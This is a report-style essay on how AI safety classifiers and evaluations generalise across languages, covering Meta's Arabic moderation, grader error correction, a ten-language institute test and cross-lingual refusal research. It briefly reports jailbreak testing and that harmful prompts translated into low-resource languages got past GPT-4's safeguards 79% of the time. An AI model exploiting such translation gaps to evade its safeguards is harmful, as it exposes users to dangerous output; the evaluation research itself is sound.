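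The evidence is clearer for one Arabic word, "shaheed". It is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for civilians killed in war. Meta used to treat the word as praise when people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and it sometimes removed ordinary mourning too, including a man's tribute to his mother after an Israeli strike in Gaza. The complaints include 17 cases involving the word, all from before Meta relaxed the rule in July 2024. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven more by the end of 2025. The rule change seems to have reduced wrongful removals, which years of work on classifiers had not done.

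No similar collection of complaints covers wrongful removals in Hebrew. On harmful posts that moderation missed, 7amleh reported in 2025 that its own AI tool had flagged more than 2.5 million Hebrew posts as harmful in 2024, but the number that were actually harmful depends on the tool's false-positive rate.

Meta could make the missing comparison. It would need a random sample of Arabic and Hebrew posts, including ones its software had passed, plus extra posts that the software scored as likely to be hostile, because hostile speech is rare. Native speakers who know the region would label the posts without seeing Meta's decisions, and Meta would publish the false-positive and detection rates for Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and other Arabic dialects. Rechecking only the posts that Meta removed, or only those that users complained about, would not show how many hostile posts Meta missed.

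## What safety evaluations built on Western data can show about other populations

Meta could measure its errors in Arabic and Hebrew directly by labelling a sample of posts in each language. Most evaluations don't have such a sample for every population. Researchers test a system on the people and languages they have data for, and others then apply the result to populations outside that data.

This is usually called the problem of external validity. In their 1963 chapter *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley contrast external validity with internal validity. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference that the researchers observed. Its external validity is how far the result holds for other populations, settings and ways of measuring. Campbell and Stanley were writing about experiments on teaching, but their argument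 applies to any test.

Campbell and Stanley accept David Hume's point that logic alone can never justify generalizing beyond the cases tested. Researchers generalize anyway, by guessing which differences matter. Someone testing iron bars can ignore whether a bar has been weighed before but not how it lies in the Earth's magnetic field, and they know this only from experience with iron. These guesses rest on a general assumption that Campbell and Stanley call the "stickiness" of nature: the more alike two situations are, the more likely they are to follow the same laws.

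The practical advice is to take fewer pupils from each school and include more schools. The audit of Facebook's contest used about 19 clips from each of 260 people in five American cities. By the same reasoning, two clips from each of 2,500 people in many countries would have cost more to collect but would have shown much better how the detectors perform on people in general.

### Carrying an error rate to another population

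Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer listing threats to external validity over stating the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere. Listing threats looks prudent, while a stated assumption invites criticism. Their own work is mainly about the effects of treatments, but the simplest of their methods also works for error rates:

false-positive rate in the new population = sum over conditions of (false-positive rate in that condition × share of the new population's genuine items in that condition)

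Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean genuine recordings and 12% of heavily compressed ones. If 10% of the genuine recordings in a test are compressed, the detector's overall false-positive rate is 3%. For a country where 70% are compressed, the formula predicts 9%. The same calculation with fakes gives the detection rate.

The prediction is only as good as its assumptions, and earlier cases in this report break every one of them:

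| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Within each condition, the error rate is the same in both populations | Danish and Welsh fakes from one generator probably differed in voice as well as language |
| The test covered every condition that is common in the new population | Detectors had not trained on walkie-talkie audio like the recording from Sudan |
| Someone knows how common each condition is there | Nobody has sampled how compressed people's videos are in Gabon |
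| The same item deserves the same label | "Ceca" is a trade agreement to most people and a slur in Singapore |
| The system and its threshold are the same | Meta used a threshold of 25% for Palestinian comments and 80% normally |

The first assumption is the hardest to check, because the recorded condition may only be a proxy for the one that affects the result. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York. If the treatment works differently at different ages and New Yorkers are older, the researchers should reweight the results by age. But suppose they recorded language skills as a rough sign of age, and those skills differ between the cities. Some adjustment is necessary if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and learn languages earlier. In that second case, the original result already applies and reweighting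 would make it wrong. The data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the skills differ.

A face labelled "dark" in AI-Face may be a lighter-skinned face in shadow. If the detection errors depend on lighting, reweighting the AI-Face error rates by the share of dark-skinned people in Nigeria would give a wrong estimate for that country.

Unlabelled files from the new population can show a developer which conditions are common there, but not whether the system judges them correctly. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that estimating performance without local labels requires an assumption that no one can test with the available data. For a safety classifier, the assumption is that a given text is equally likely to be harmful in both populations. They suggest varying the assumption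 to see how much the estimate depends on it. This is sensible, but it produces a range of estimates that only local labels can narrow.

### How a weak grader makes a model look safe

A classifier that works badly in some language also distorts safety evaluations of other systems when it is used to grade their answers in that language. To evaluate a language model's safety, researchers typically send it thousands of prompts and have a second model, the grader, label each answer safe or unsafe. The grader is a safety classifier too, so it has its own detection rate and false-positive rate.

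If the true rate is the share of answers that really are unsafe, the grader flags some of those answers correctly and some of the remaining ones by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Here is what three graders would report about a model. The first two graders are invented, and the third has roughly the error rates of the large version of HaloGuard 1.0 on Hindi prompts.

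| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Reported if 20% of answers are unsafe | Reported if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 20.6% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 2% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| 91% | 61% | 67% | 61% |

Suppose both sets of figures came from the same grader, the first in English and the second in Swahili. A model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time in both languages would look a third safer in Swahili. If 32% of its Swahili answers were unsafe, it would look equally safe in both.

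The error can also go the other way, as with the third grader. When harmful answers are rare, most flags can be wrong even with a good grader, just as with rare fakes. About two thirds of the 2.9% of answers flagged in the last column are harmless.

### Correcting for the grader

If the grader's two error rates are known, the equation can be turned round:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

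For the Swahili grader this gives (13.6 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 20%, which is the right answer. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders. The paper estimates the two error rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled, and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both this set and the test.

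The labelled answers have to come from the population being tested. If researchers correct the Swahili result with the English error rates, they get (13.6 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 12.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 13.6% but looks more trustworthy. Lee and colleagues show that their method still works if the test has a different mix of good and bad answers from the labelled set. But the grader's error rates must be the same in both, and they may differ when the language changes.

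*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates measured on one set of answers can be badly misleading when applied to another. Fiedler had graders mark two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one grader's detection rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 points for one model's answers but by only 9 points for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small mistake in either rate matters much more when that difference is small. Fiedler compared models, not languages, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

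Having too few labels also causes problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which isn't about safety, estimated one grader's error rate from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected results came out below zero.

Suppose the graders in the first two rows of the table mark 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 unsafe and 100 safe local answers to measure each grader's errors. With Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of unsafe answers runs from about 15% to 24% for the strong grader and from 12% to 26% for the weak one. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, the interval would be about 15% to 26%, so the weak grader adds nothing to the human labels. In practice the comparison is even less favourable to the weak grader, because finding 100 unsafe answers would mean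 reading about 500 at random.

Automatic grading therefore saves the most work in languages where the grader is already good. In languages where the grader is poor, a smaller test marked entirely by people may be better.

### The joint test in ten languages

In 2025, a network of government AI safety institutes and other official bodies jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, whose participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

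The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts in all, using software and people, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model graded the answers, and people then labelled them. Where the labels differed, the institutes used the human one, so the grader's mistakes didn't distort the main results.

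On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, though Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which. The rates for other languages were usually slightly lower than for English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers in that category were acceptable. On privacy, however, the rate was lower for English than for several other languages.

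The grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, it disagreed on no more than 5%. The amount of text available in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well a grader works in it, since the grader did far worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili, which has less text. Cantonese had an advantage because its test left out jailbreaking, the category that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

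Most often, the grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One model was asked, in effect, whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It listed some legal and ethical considerations and explained what the test requires. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

This suggests that misses were the main problem, but the correction formula can't use a disagreement rate, because it combines misses with false alarms. If a quarter of the Japanese answers were unacceptable, for example, 18.9% disagreement could mean that the grader flagged only 24% of them and no acceptable answers, or that it flagged all of them and 25% of the acceptable ones. Applying the formula would require separate miss and false-alarm rates to be published for each language.

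The human labels have weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts pointless. One was meant to test copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

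Some Telugu answers were gibberish, neither safe nor useful. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such answers. Without it, a model could look safer in a language only because it wrote that language too poorly to give dangerous instructions.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The joint exercise included more human checking than most tests do. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of safety and ten of general ability. They scored each from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as whether native speakers wrote the material and whether the results are broken down by language.

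Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. The ability benchmarks show that researchers already know how to collect such material. The safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialects and mixed languages (0.44 on average), and 18 of the 27 do not account for them. Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless text.

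Safety evaluations can miss serious failures if they leave out harmless prompts or don't report results for each language. One study tested filters that block prompts with high perplexity, on the theory that language models assign low probability to attacks. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages. A benchmark made only of attacks would have made these filters look excellent. In another study, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 79% in Singlish and 2% in Tamil, a gap that an average across languages would have obscured.

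Less data doesn't always mean worse results, though. In a set of hate speech detection contests, the best system for Bodo, a small language of north-east India, scored 0.85, and the best English system scored 0.81. The Bodo annotators agreed with each other far more than the English ones did, so the Bodo test probably had clearer labels and easier items. Differences in scores between languages therefore partly reflect differences in how annotators labelled the tests.

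Mustafa and Wu describe translation from English as the dominant way of making benchmarks, which is a little too strong. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, only two are fully translated, eight were made entirely by native speakers, two are synthetic, and 25 mix several methods. Their scores are also approximate. When a second rater scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two raters agreed exactly on 51% of the scores and were within one point on 92%.

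In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on making models safe as well as benchmarks. They narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, using a language model for some of the screening. They conclude that safety training carries over poorly to low-resource languages, and that African languages have especially few tests. They cite a 2023 result in which harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages.

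The review shows that many researchers have found a gap, but it can't establish the gap's current size because it has no pooled estimate and some of the models it covers are years out of date. It also includes only studies in English, which is a weakness in a review of this subject.

### How many items a local test needs

Small local tests are better than none, but they can't support precise claims. If a classifier makes five errors on 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors on 300 items, so even a perfect score on that test rules out only rates above about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after an error-free test is about 3 divided by the number of items, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 items.

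These numbers apply to each error rate in each group separately. A test of 300 posts with 30 harmful ones has only 30 items for measuring misses.

Comparing groups takes more items, about 430 from each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. In the joint exercise, one model did about 8% worse on privacy in English than in its best other language, and the other did about 14% worse. Each language had at most 148 privacy prompts, and English was compared with the best of several languages, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

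This problem gets worse as a table includes more languages. If a classifier has a true error rate of 5% in each of 20 languages and is tested on 100 items per language, there is a 73% chance that at least one language will show an error rate of 9% or more. Someone will probably try to explain that result as a fault in the classifier, even though it arose by chance.

All this assumes the items are independent. If 100 people each supply 19 clips and the errors on one person's clips have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,900 clips provide only as much information as about 410 independent ones. This is the statistical reason for Campbell and Stanley's advice about schools.

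### Testing everywhere or extrapolating

The best argument for broad local testing is that people have been bad at guessing the results. Most fake-speech detectors caught more fakes in low-resource languages, where one would expect them to do worst, and the amount of training data in a language was only weakly related to performance. Most of the AI-Face detectors wrongly flagged light faces more often than dark ones, the reverse of what earlier audits had suggested. If even the direction of a gap is hard to predict, adding a safety margin to a result from Western data isn't enough.

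There are about 7,000 languages, most with several dialects, and nobody can test every combination of language, phone and harm. Native material is also expensive to produce. According to Mustafa and Wu, one African hate-speech dataset took more than 20 institutions to build, and another project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts.

But cost is a weaker excuse for a large company than it sounds. If three people in each of 100 languages each labelled 500 answers, at two minutes an answer, the work would take 5,000 hours and cost between $95,000 and $270,000 at those rates. Writing good prompts and finding qualified people would add a lot to this, and even the labelling may be too expensive for a university group. For the companies that build the leading models, the bigger obstacle is probably finding and organising the people.

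Another reply is that local tests are unnecessary if the same mechanism operates everywhere. Campbell and Stanley themselves observe that physics and chemistry advanced without representative samples, and nobody tests the boiling point of water in every country. If a language model used the same internal representation to recognise harm in every language, testing it in a few languages might be enough.

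Lemofouet and colleagues cite two studies that support this idea. One found that models trained for safety refuse harmful requests through a similar internal pattern in different languages, and the other found a small set of artificial neurons that several languages share.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the shared pattern in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They recorded a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers for each prompt, and subtracted the average for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, *r*, that separates the two in English. They did the same in each African language to get a second direction, *s*, and calculated

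share retained = (*s* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It is 100% if harmful prompts move the model as far along the English direction as they do in English, and 0% if they don't move it that way at all.

Literal translations retained less than 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and the share was negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture changed most of these shares little, so the problem seems to come mainly from the languages.

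This is good evidence against relying on a shared mechanism in these languages, but it isn't proof that the models are unsafe in them. Oppong and colleagues measured internal activity, not how often the models refused, and a model might refuse in Hausa through a different mechanism. The same figure for a language like French, where refusals carry over well, would help show how low 10% is. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may represent these languages better.

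Developers still need to show that a mechanism is shared before relying on it, and there is a fairly inexpensive way to do this. A developer could test 20 varied languages thoroughly, use the results from 15 to predict the error rates in the other five, and check the predictions. If they are accurate, extrapolating to similar languages becomes reasonable. If they are off by 20 percentage points, claims about untested languages could be off by as much.

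### What the rules require

Some EU laws already require reporting of results by language or group. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language of the EU's member states. This includes Maltese and Irish but not Arabic or Hebrew, regardless of how many people in Europe post in those languages. The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to tell users, "when appropriate", how those systems perform on the specific groups they are meant for.

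Mustafa and Wu want benchmarks to report results for each language separately by default, including false positives, and suggest that regulators consider differences between languages when setting standards. Reporting false positives and misses separately matters as much as which languages a benchmark covers. If 3% of the posts in Maltese break a platform's rules, a classifier that never flags anything in Maltese is 97% accurate but misses every violation.
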